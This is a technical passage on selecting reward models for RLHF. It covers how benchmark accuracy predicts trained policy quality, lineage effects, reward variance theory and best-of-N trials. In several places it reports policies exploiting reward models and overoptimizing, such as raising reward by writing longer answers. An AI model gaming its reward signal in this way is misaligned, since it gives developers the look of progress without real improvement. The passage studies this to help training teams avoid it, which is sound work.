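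The correlation between accuracy and Arena score depends heavily on two of the nine reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which had the highest accuracy on the votes and produced the best two policies. The overall accuracies and Arena scores in the table have a correlation of 0.71 across all nine reward models, which falls to 0.28 without the Athene pair. Dropping the top two would weaken almost any correlation, because it narrows the range, but there is still little evidence that accuracy could rank the other seven. Accuracy in each reward model's weakest category (the lowest of its six unscaled accuracies) has a somewhat stronger correlation with the Arena scores, at 0.79 for all nine and 0.48 without the Athene pair, though seven points can't establish a correlation of that size.

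Several of the people who built PPE, including Frick, also built the Athene models. This matters for the claim that PPE predicts Arena scores, because the same group chose the test data and metrics, and much of the supporting evidence comes from its own reward models. An independent repetition with other reward models would settle whether the claim holds. The overlap gives no reason to doubt the Arena scores themselves, since voters couldn't have known which policy was which.

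DPO may also have made accuracy look more useful than it would be with other training methods. The labelling procedure used only the order of the scores, which is what accuracy measures. Because DPO trained on a fixed set of answers, the policy also could not search for new ones that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may be more prone to overoptimization and may need different qualities in a reward model. They suggest that their best-of-K curves could be more informative for PPO. These curves show how often the highest-scoring answer is correct as the number of samples grows from 1 to 32, and a downward turn is an early sign of overoptimization.

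### Similar accuracy, different policies

Testing more reward models with human votes would be very expensive. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic set-up to get more comparisons. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs of gold model and proxy.

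For each pair they measured how much of the possible improvement survives when the policy trains on the proxy:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score of a policy's answers and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The other two policies are optimised with the same settings, one against the proxy and one against the gold model. If training on the gold model raises the gold score by 2.0 and training on the proxy raises it by 1.2, the ratio, called the "normalised drop ratio", is 0.6.

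Accuracy on RewardBench items had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Even so, proxies with similar accuracy gave quite different policies. Wen and colleagues also measured how the most accurate proxy's policy ranked among the nine, by averaging one divided by its rank. A proxy that always produced the best policy would score 1, and a random pick would score about 0.31. The most accurate proxy scored 0.63 with best-of-N and 0.52 with PPO, so choosing it is better than guessing but far from reliable.

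The set-up also favours accuracy as a predictor. These reward models shared a base model and a dataset and differed mainly in the amount of label noise, which lowers accuracy and usefulness together. Leaderboard candidates differ in many other ways. In another best-of-N test, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different portions of the data, and accuracy predicted the outcome considerably less well than it did for models of different sizes trained on the same data.

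They explain the problem with a simple model of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Let $d$ be the share of the variance in the proxy score that comes from the gold score. Wen and colleagues solve for accuracy numerically, but a standard result for normal variables also gives it directly:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}, \qquad d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$$

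where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the gold score, $\sigma$ is that of the noise, and $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not a policy. In this model $d$ is also the fraction of any gain in proxy score that is real. At 75% accuracy, half of the gain is real, and at 90% accuracy about nine tenths is. If reward models behaved like this, a team could read the damage from overoptimization straight off a leaderboard.

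In the best-of-N runs, several pairs fell well away from the curve predicted by assuming independent noise. As selection became stronger, the gold score hardly dropped for any proxy with one gold model, but it fell for nearly all of them with another, including some whose accuracy was about the same as in the first case. Independent noise can't cause such a decline, because with it a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. The errors must have been systematic and concentrated in the kinds of answers that score highest.

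The choice of test pairs used to measure accuracy also mattered. For PPO, the most informative pairs had a high-quality chosen answer and a middling rejected one, while for best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO optimizing the policy more strongly, so that it soon writes mostly good answers and the reward model has to distinguish good from very good. A benchmark that pairs sound answers with obvious failures tests a distinction that matters only at the start of PPO training.

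More answers per prompt also helped. With five instead of two, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose from 0.64 to 0.67, though this small gain mostly disappeared with the number of human comparisons held constant. Using answers from the policy's own starting model did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor.

Domain scores predicted results well for best-of-N but less consistently for PPO. With best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results, while accuracy in the other categories had a correlation of at most 0.34. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics fell to 0.15. Coding accuracy was the best predictor of coding results under both methods. PPO changes one set of weights for all prompts, so what the policy learns from safety or chat prompts can also affect its performance on mathematics.

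### Later tests with published reward models

Later experiments used reward models that a team might really choose between, and the results are less encouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies against 13 reward models picked to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They ran each combination three times with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute than PPO. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 for all four policies and was sometimes negative. The ground truth was again a reward model, ArmoRM, but the researchers report similar trends when a GPT model judged the policies.

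Their theoretical analysis suggests that this happens because accuracy counts every wrong ordering as equally bad, while many wrong orderings hardly affect training. If a reward model scores a poor answer too high but still below the average for the policy's current answers, reinforcement learning will generally make that answer less likely anyway. Errors on answers the policy almost never writes also do little harm. Some errors even help. If the policy often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes an excellent one, scoring the mediocre answer too low can stop the policy from settling on it. Which errors matter therefore depends on the policy, but a public leaderboard gives a reward model the same score whatever policy it will be used to train.

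LLM judges have the same problem. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges that scored almost identically on three benchmarks. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, got 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and 65.2% on PPE's human votes. RRM-32B, trained specifically as a judge, got 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. (The RewardBench 2 figures are for single pairs, so they are higher than leaderboard scores.) Each judge then provided the reward for training a copy of the same 8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

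Lai and colleagues examined the judges' reasons for their verdicts. In 59% of the cases where RRM-32B chose the right answer on HelpSteer3, its reasons didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might prefer the better answer for its bullet points when the real difference was its sympathy for the user. That judge is right on the benchmark pair, but a policy trained on its verdicts learns to write bullet points. Across the few judges they tested, ordinary accuracy correlated with the trained policies' average results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.92 or more. They were promoting this score, which they had invented, and they used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both to write the reference explanations and to check the judges against them. The divergence between the two training runs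 doesn't depend on the new score or on Gemini's work.

A model developer reached a similar conclusion after training policies against reward models of several sizes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores generally track reward-model quality, but that a higher score does not necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. The differences depended more on how easily the policy could exploit each reward model. With a 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, while a 72B one kept lengths much more stable and gave the best ArenaHard results. This contradicts the PPE experiment on the value of size, perhaps because Frick and colleagues compared reward models from different developers. Size may be of little use for comparing reward models from different families, even if it helps within one family.

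### Drawing up the shortlist

A shortlist should identify the reward models worth trying, without ranking them. Its length depends on how many trials the team can run.

The first step is to drop candidates that score close to chance on questions with checkable answers. Chance is 50% for pairs and 25% in most of RewardBench 2. On human votes, a better floor than 50% is the score from simply picking the longer answer, which is nearly 60% on PPE. As the OffsetBias case shows, one bad result isn't enough to reject a reward model, but a candidate that does badly on both human votes and correctness can be dropped. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was last of the nine on both, and the policy trained with it did not improve. The evidence for this step is limited. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest vote accuracy of all the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested, but they trained no policies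 with the ones that did worst on correctness, so much of the support for rejecting low scorers comes from the flipped-label experiments.

The next step is to read the scores for the domains that the training prompts will cover and ignore the overall average, which reflects someone else's view of how much each domain matters. On PPE's coding test, InternLM2-7B picked the working program in only 44% of pairs and Nemotron-4-340B in 49%, compared with 74% for OffsetBias. InternLM2-7B still produced the third-best chat policy, so a team building a general chat model might keep it on the shortlist, while a team building a coding assistant should probably leave it out.

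The next step is to compare the candidates on their weakest relevant domain. If the domains differ in difficulty, every candidate's lowest raw score will fall in the hardest one, so the scores need rescaling first. The method Frick and colleagues used can be applied in a spreadsheet by subtracting the mean score of all candidates in each domain, dividing by the standard deviation, and then taking each candidate's lowest value. A reward model that is half a standard deviation above average in every domain but one, where it is two below, deserves more suspicion than its mean alone would justify. Domains that will never come up in training can be left out.

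The team should check for leaked test data before relying on these scores. A reward model that has trained on a benchmark's prompts may score well because it has memorized them. Frick and colleagues accept that this could happen to PPE. Its votes are public, and its correctness prompts come from well-known tests that may also be in the training data of the language model the reward model is built on. If a reward model's developers have published their preference data, the team can search it for exact and near matches with the benchmark's prompts. If they haven't, the team can check indirectly by comparing scores on a newer benchmark. Most scores fall on a harder test, but if one candidate's score falls much further than its rivals', the team has reason to suspect leakage. PPE's developers can also renew the benchmark by collecting new votes or adding another test that a program can mark.

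Finally, teams can treat small gaps as ties, partly because of sampling error. For a score $p$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A reward model that passes 40% of the 160 instruction-following prompts in RewardBench 2 has a 95% interval of almost ±8 points. Comparing two candidates on the same prompts is more precise, because only the prompts on which they disagree affect the gap. If one candidate passes 20 prompts that the other fails, and fails 12 that the other passes, it leads by five points, but two equally good reward models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

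Larger benchmarks reduce this error but don't make the ranking reliable. PPE has enough votes to measure accuracy to within about a point. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B beat OffsetBias on those votes by more than three points, yet the policy trained with it finished 24 Arena points lower. A reasonable margin for a tie on PPE is therefore at least three points, but this figure rests on one experiment, and other benchmarks will need their own.

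Suppose a team looking for a chat reward model in 2024 could test only four of nine candidates. The four with the highest accuracy on human votes were the two Athene models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2-7B. These four also ranked highest when each model was judged by its weakest category. Three of them produced the three best policies, but training with Skywork did not improve the policy. The team could not have predicted this from Skywork's vote accuracy, which was slightly higher than InternLM2-7B's. The team would also have left OffsetBias off the shortlist, even though it produced a good policy, unless they had given extra weight to correctness and kept a place for it.

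## Checking a candidate against your own policy and prompts

A reward model that works well for one policy can be nearly useless for another. Besides the errors that Shang and colleagues studied, its usefulness seems to depend on whether the reward model and the policy share a training history and similar prompts, and on how widely the reward model spreads its scores over the policy's answers. A team therefore has to test each shortlisted reward model with its own policy and prompts.

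### RewardBench 2 scores in best-of-16 sampling

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' RewardBench 2 scores with their results in best-of-N sampling and PPO. For best-of-N, Tülu 3 8B SFT, the Tülu 3 model before preference training, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt, and the researchers graded that answer. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests.

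The Factuality domain was the best single predictor. Math domain scores strongly predicted results in both coding and mathematics. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

A team choosing among strong candidates will probably see a weaker relationship, because the 113 reward models covered a wide range of scores. The choice of generator also mattered. When Malik and colleagues tried three stronger models, including the finished Tülu 3 8B, so many of the 16 answers were correct that picking a correct one was not much of a test.

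### The same benchmark and PPO

For the PPO experiment, Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT against 17 of their own reward models, using prompts from Tülu 3's preference data and a $\beta$ of 0.05. They averaged each policy's scores over nine tests and reported the best intermediate checkpoint from several hyperparameter settings. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and the version of Tülu 3 8B trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

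| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu base model, data including Tülu's prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu base model, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu base model, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as base model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

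The nine reward models in the top row produced policies of almost the same quality, although their benchmark scores differed by nearly 19 points. The best policy of all came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. Within this group, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.26, which is no evidence of a relationship with only nine models. Two of the nine had the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies differed by 0.8 points, so chance could explain much of the 1.2-point range among the nine policies.

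Low benchmark scores were more informative. Malik and colleagues trained three reward models on preference data with deliberately flipped labels. The one that scored 42.0 gave the policy a modest improvement, the one that scored 21.9 gave it none, and the one that scored 6.1 lowered the policy's average by 16 points. These results support using a benchmark to reject bad candidates. But a few bad candidates can also make a benchmark look more useful than it is. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the worst one.

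The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, but they worked poorly in PPO. The one that led on both measures raised the policy's average score by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with a lower $\beta$ of 0.0325, and the gap remained. A team could therefore choose a reward model from a leaderboard, confirm the choice with best-of-N, and still get almost no improvement from it in PPO.

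Checking another benchmark would not have revealed the problem. In an appendix, Malik and colleagues scored the same 17 reward models on the original RewardBench, on the correctness and human-vote parts of PPE, and on RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style and length mislead a reward model. All three Llama-based reward models scored higher than all nine successful ones on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE. On the human-vote part, they were level with the best of the nine.

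### What lineage means here

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to lineage, the chain of base and fine-tuned models from which a model descends. The lineages they call different are surprisingly close. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their post-training. Reward models built on the final Tülu 3 8B, after DPO and reinforcement learning, worked about as well as those built on the SFT version. The results in this experiment therefore depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same post-training chain. The researchers tested no reward models from more distant families in PPO, because they used only models with the policy's tokenizer.

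They did not establish why lineage matters, but another of their experiments suggests a partial explanation. They had reward models score the answers that eight language models gave to 977 prompts, then ranked each prompt's answers by score. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or from its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it persisted among reward models trained on the same data. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may therefore reward a Tülu policy partly for sounding like Llama. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes good answers and imitating it should not do much harm.

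The reward model's training data also mattered. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data shared the policy's lineage, but they produced policies two or three points worse than those from the nine successful reward models. Skywork's data weren't harmful in themselves, because three of the nine were trained on Skywork and Tülu data together. Malik and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the prompts used in PPO. However, Tülu's preference data also contain answers written by Tülu 3 8B SFT. The lack of those answers could have mattered more than the lack of matching prompts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

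The evidence for the lineage effect comes from three reward models and one 8B policy. Choosing the best checkpoint of each run would also hide any later overoptimization. Frick and colleagues found a counterexample in their training experiment, though they used DPO instead of PPO. A reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family improved a Llama 3.1 policy, while Skywork's Llama 3.1 reward model did not. Lineage is a good reason to test a candidate more carefully, but not enough reason to reject it.

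Malik and colleagues advise teams to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the finished model. A team would train a reward model from its own SFT model, using the published preference data and training settings plus pairs built from its own prompts. This takes extra work, but little compute compared with PPO. The advice is harder to follow when a developer has released the weights but not the data. For best-of-N, the downloaded model is usually fine.

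### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores. They define reward variance for a prompt $x$ as the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy would write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

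Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers from the policy. As the last expression shows, reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two such answers. Answers that the policy almost never generates hardly affect it. The same reward model can therefore have a high reward variance with one policy and a low one with another.

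The effect on training follows from the gradient, the direction in which reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights $\theta$. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of the expected reward on a prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Each answer changes the weights in proportion to how far its score is from the average. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the policy barely changes, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

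A small gradient at the start might not matter if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, because low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small. From this they derive a lower bound on $t_\gamma$, the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by an amount $\gamma$. With scores between −1 and 1,

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

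where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $L$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $J$ is the greatest sensitivity of the policy's outputs to its weights during training. Apart from those terms, the minimum time is proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. The bound applies whether one measures progress by the reward model's own scores or by true quality.

### A worked example

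Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and another scores them 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Both rank the answers in the same order, so they are equally accurate on these answers.

| | Narrow scores | Wide scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.515 | 0.5 |
| Distances from the mean | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4 |
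| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.085 |

The variances differ by a factor of 680. The cube root of 680 is about 8.8, so if every prompt looked like this one, the lower bound on training time would be about nine times as high for the narrow scores. The real training times could differ by a larger or smaller factor, because both may be far above their lower bounds.

The raw comparison may also be misleading, because reward models score on different scales. Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$ without adding any information about the answers. It also has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. If the narrow scores were just the wide ones scaled down, keeping the same $\beta$ would make the KL penalty about 26 times as heavy relative to the reward.

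Normalisation removes these differences in units. One method is to score a shared pool of answers from many language models with both reward models, then divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on that pool. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02 for the narrow scorer and 0.4 for the wide one. After normalisation, the variances on the policy's four answers become 0.31 and 0.53, and the bounds differ by only about 20%, so the narrow scorer was mostly using smaller units. But if both have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the pool, the 680-fold difference in variance remains. In that case, the narrow scorer can separate answers from different models but hardly separates this policy's answers, which is the problem the theory describes.

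Some versions of GRPO normalise differently, dividing the rewards in each group of answers by the group's standard deviation. This would give both sets of scores in the example a variance of 1, so the difference would disappear, but it would also magnify any noise in the narrow scores. Razin and colleagues raise a similar objection to multiplying a reward model's scores by a large number. In preliminary experiments, such scaling did not change their results.

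### What the theory implies for choosing a reward model

Razin and colleagues conclude from the bound that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve a policy, while a far less accurate one can improve it quickly. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly will still improve the policy slowly if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Another reward model might give one excellent answer a high score and quickly make that answer more likely, even though it puts nearly everything else in the wrong order.

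The best reward model also depends on the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, and one reward model gives a high score only to the first while another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that already writes the first answer fairly often will learn quickly from the first reward model. It will learn slowly from the second, because it almost never writes the answer that earns a high score. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second answer, so no single ranking of the two reward models is right for both policies.

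These proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the two conclusions above apply to policies with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, which no real language model has. The lower bound covers ordinary language models, but it is too loose to predict how long a training run will take. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens, the factor $8L^2$ in its denominator is 8 million.

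For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, since only the order of the scores affects which answer is selected. This fits the results from RewardBench 2, where accuracy predicted best-of-16 performance much better than it predicted PPO performance.

### Testing reward variance in training

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained reward models for a small policy, Pythia-2.8B after SFT. They used ArmoRM as the gold model and varied the share of prompts whose preference pairs came from the policy's own answers. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback. They also made an artificial reward model by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows each reward model's normalised variance and accuracy.

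| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

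They trained the policy on each reward model three times with RLOO. The squeezed reward model raised the gold score much more slowly than the less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the learned reward models even improved the gold score faster than the gold model did. But with longer training on a learned reward model, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

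After one epoch, reward variance correlated with the increase in gold score at 0.83 across the six reward models other than the gold model. Accuracy correlated with the increase at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and at −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlations depend heavily on the squeezed reward model, which combines perfect accuracy with very low variance, a combination nobody would produce by ordinary training, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the five reward models that the researchers trained in the usual way, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. The experiment does show that it is risky to test accuracy on other models' answers. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback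 pairs had the best accuracy of the five on UltraFeedback and the worst on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this pattern tended to train policies poorly and lead to overoptimization.

They also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the gold score most varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the lowest scorer on RewardBench, had the highest reward variance with every policy. Higher variance makes a policy change faster, and training with RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest increases in the score it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for these increases to produce the best gold scores.

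### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models are better than highly accurate ones. They trained separate reward models to score the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers to ambiguous factual questions, and saved each one at different points in training, from almost untrained to fully trained. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with PPO. For all three qualities, the best policies came from reward models of intermediate accuracy.

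Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models may have overfitted their training data, but they leave tests on other kinds of data to future work. Their measurements only partly fit the reward-variance theory. On relevance and completeness, the most successful reward model gave more variable rewards during training than the most accurate one, but on factuality its rewards were less variable.

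The judges are the main weakness of the experiment. Three other reward models judged the trained policies, with accuracies on their own test items of 77.8% for factuality, 69.6% for relevance and 70.9% for completeness. They were less than a percentage point more accurate than the best candidates, and a policy could look better because a judge's errors favored it.

The researchers' search for the best policy may also have favoured moderately accurate reward models. They compared many combinations of reward-model accuracy and training length, but only a few included the most accurate reward model. Even if accuracy made no difference, the best result would usually come from a moderately accurate one. They acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture. The paradox is therefore weak evidence for avoiding an accurate reward model, though it is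 consistent with findings from stronger studies that the most accurate candidate isn't always the best choice.

### Choosing a base model for a reward model

A team that copies a recipe has to decide which language model to build the reward model on. In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench used a Llama 3 model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was a good default by training reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, all on the same small preference datasets. The best base model in each size group gave a RewardBench score 3% to 14% higher, in relative terms, than its Llama 3 counterpart. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models were consistently better.

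Trying every base model takes a lot of compute, and the study used about 4,500 GPU-hours. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore looked for a way to predict the results from 33 public tests of language models. Several of these tests correlated with reward-model performance at 0.8 or more, but the models that scored highest on them often weren't the best base models. A formula that combined two coding tests, a safety test, IFEval and the number of parameters was better at finding the top five to ten.

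They also measured the effect of each post-training stage. Malik and colleagues ran a similar comparison on RewardBench 2, with larger preference datasets.

| Base model of the reward model | RewardBench, Ahrabian and colleagues | RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no post-training | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 80.2 | 68.7 |
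| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Both comparisons show a clear gain from SFT. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO and reinforcement learning after SFT made the model a worse base for reward modelling, but the RewardBench 2 results show no such decline. The difference could come from the benchmark or the training data. A team that already has an SFT model has little reason to wait for a later checkpoint.

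The base model's strengths also carried over to the reward model. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on the Math domain, slightly higher than the 69.9 scored by one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model ten times larger.

These comparisons cover only benchmark scores. Ahrabian and colleagues trained no policies, and Malik and colleagues didn't use their Qwen-based reward models in PPO. As a base for a reward model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was better than Tülu 3 8B SFT on RewardBench 2 but much worse for training the Tülu policy. For best-of-N, it makes sense to look for the strongest base model of a suitable size. For PPO, the team's own SFT model is the safer starting point, and a stronger outside model is worth using only if it does well in a pilot run.

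### Checks to run on each candidate

A team can check a candidate reward model's lineage in a few minutes. The model's published description normally names its base model, which the team can trace back to the point where its history separates from the policy's. A shared pretrained model isn't enough, as the Llama 3.1 8B Instruct results show. If the post-training chains differ and the team plans to use PPO, it should consider using the candidate's recipe to train a reward model from its own SFT model.

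A candidate needs more engineering if its tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, differs from the policy's. The training code must then turn each answer back into text, add the reward model's own chat formatting and split the text again. The reward model also can't easily serve as the starting point for PPO's value model, which has to follow the policy's answer token by token. Even if the tokenizers match, the chat formatting may differ. The team can score the same few dozen answers with the developer's example code and its own training code, and any difference in the scores points to a bug.

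Checking prompt overlap requires the candidate's preference data, or at least a description of them. The team can sort a sample of its training prompts by topic, language and length and look for groups that are rare or absent in those data. Overlap with the PPO prompts is desirable, unlike overlap with a benchmark's prompts. The nine successful reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment had all trained on preference data from the same mix that later supplied the PPO prompts. It also helps if the candidate's preference data include answers from the policy or a closely related model.

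Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers takes more work because the team has to label them. It samples two or more answers to each of several hundred training prompts and marks the better one, using a program where one can check the answer and human annotators otherwise. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of around 65%, the 95% interval is almost ±5 points, just narrow enough to separate the best and worst of the five ordinary reward models in the Pythia experiment (66.0% and 58.7%) but not those in between. Wen and colleagues found that using the policy's own answers did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor, so the check is most useful for finding candidates that do well on a benchmark but score close to chance on those answers.

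Score spread needs no labels. The team can have the policy write eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts, score them all, and calculate the variance for each prompt separately. It then does the same with answers to those prompts from a varied group of other models, and divides:

$$\text{relative spread} = \frac{\text{average variance per prompt over the policy's answers}}{\text{average variance per prompt over the other models' answers}}$$

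Calculating the variance separately for each prompt matters because a reward model may score every answer to one prompt higher than every answer to another, and the policy can't learn from that difference. The division removes differences in units, so the team can compare candidates on the same answers. No study has established a minimum value. A candidate whose relative spread is a small fraction of its rivals' will probably train the policy slowly, but the candidate with the highest value isn't necessarily the best, as with RM-Gemma-2B. It helps to check whether the scores on the prompts with the widest spread follow quality or something superficial, such as length.

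If a promising candidate has low reward variance, training it partly on pairs of the policy's own answers may help. In the Pythia experiment, replacing UltraFeedback pairs with such pairs for three quarters of the prompts nearly doubled the reward variance, from 0.314 to 0.616, and raised accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 65.6%. Accuracy on UltraFeedback fell by only three points. Replacing the remaining quarter added almost nothing to the variance and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by another ten points, so a mixture is probably better than using the policy's answers alone.

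## Running best-of-N trials and short pilot runs

None of these checks shows how good the policy will be after training. To find out, a team can run trials on the remaining candidates, in order of increasing compute: best-of-N sampling, then DPO on pairs that the candidate has labelled, then PPO. The later trials more closely match the conditions of the main run, so dropping weak candidates early leaves more compute for the comparisons that matter most.

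### Best-of-N on the team's own prompts

The team picks a few hundred prompts that resemble its users' requests and whose answers it can grade. The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, and every candidate reward model scores the same answers. Ivison and colleagues also kept the answers the same in their comparison, so that only the reward models' scores could cause a difference. The team then grades the answer each candidate ranks highest.

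If a program can grade the answers, grading all 16 is worthwhile because it gives the trial a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the average grade, which is what picking at random would score on average. The ceiling is the share of prompts with at least one correct answer. If the floor is 50% and the ceiling is 80%, a candidate that reaches 65% has achieved half of the possible improvement. If the floor and ceiling are close together, the prompts are too easy or too hard to separate the candidates.

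The same grades also show what would have happened with fewer samples. Let $q_{(i)}$ be the grade of the answer that the reward model ranks $i$-th out of $N$. The expected grade of best-of-$n$, for any $n$ up to $N$, is

$$\hat q_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N-n+1} \frac{\binom{N-i}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; q_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the $i$-th answer would rank highest in a random draw of $n$ answers. With 16 answers and $n = 4$, the top answer has a weight of 0.25 and the next one 0.20. A curve that rises up to $n = 4$ and then falls is a bad sign, because the answers with the highest scores are worse than those slightly below them. A curve that keeps rising is less informative, because PPO can move the policy much further than picking one of 16 answers does.

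### A DPO run on each candidate's labels

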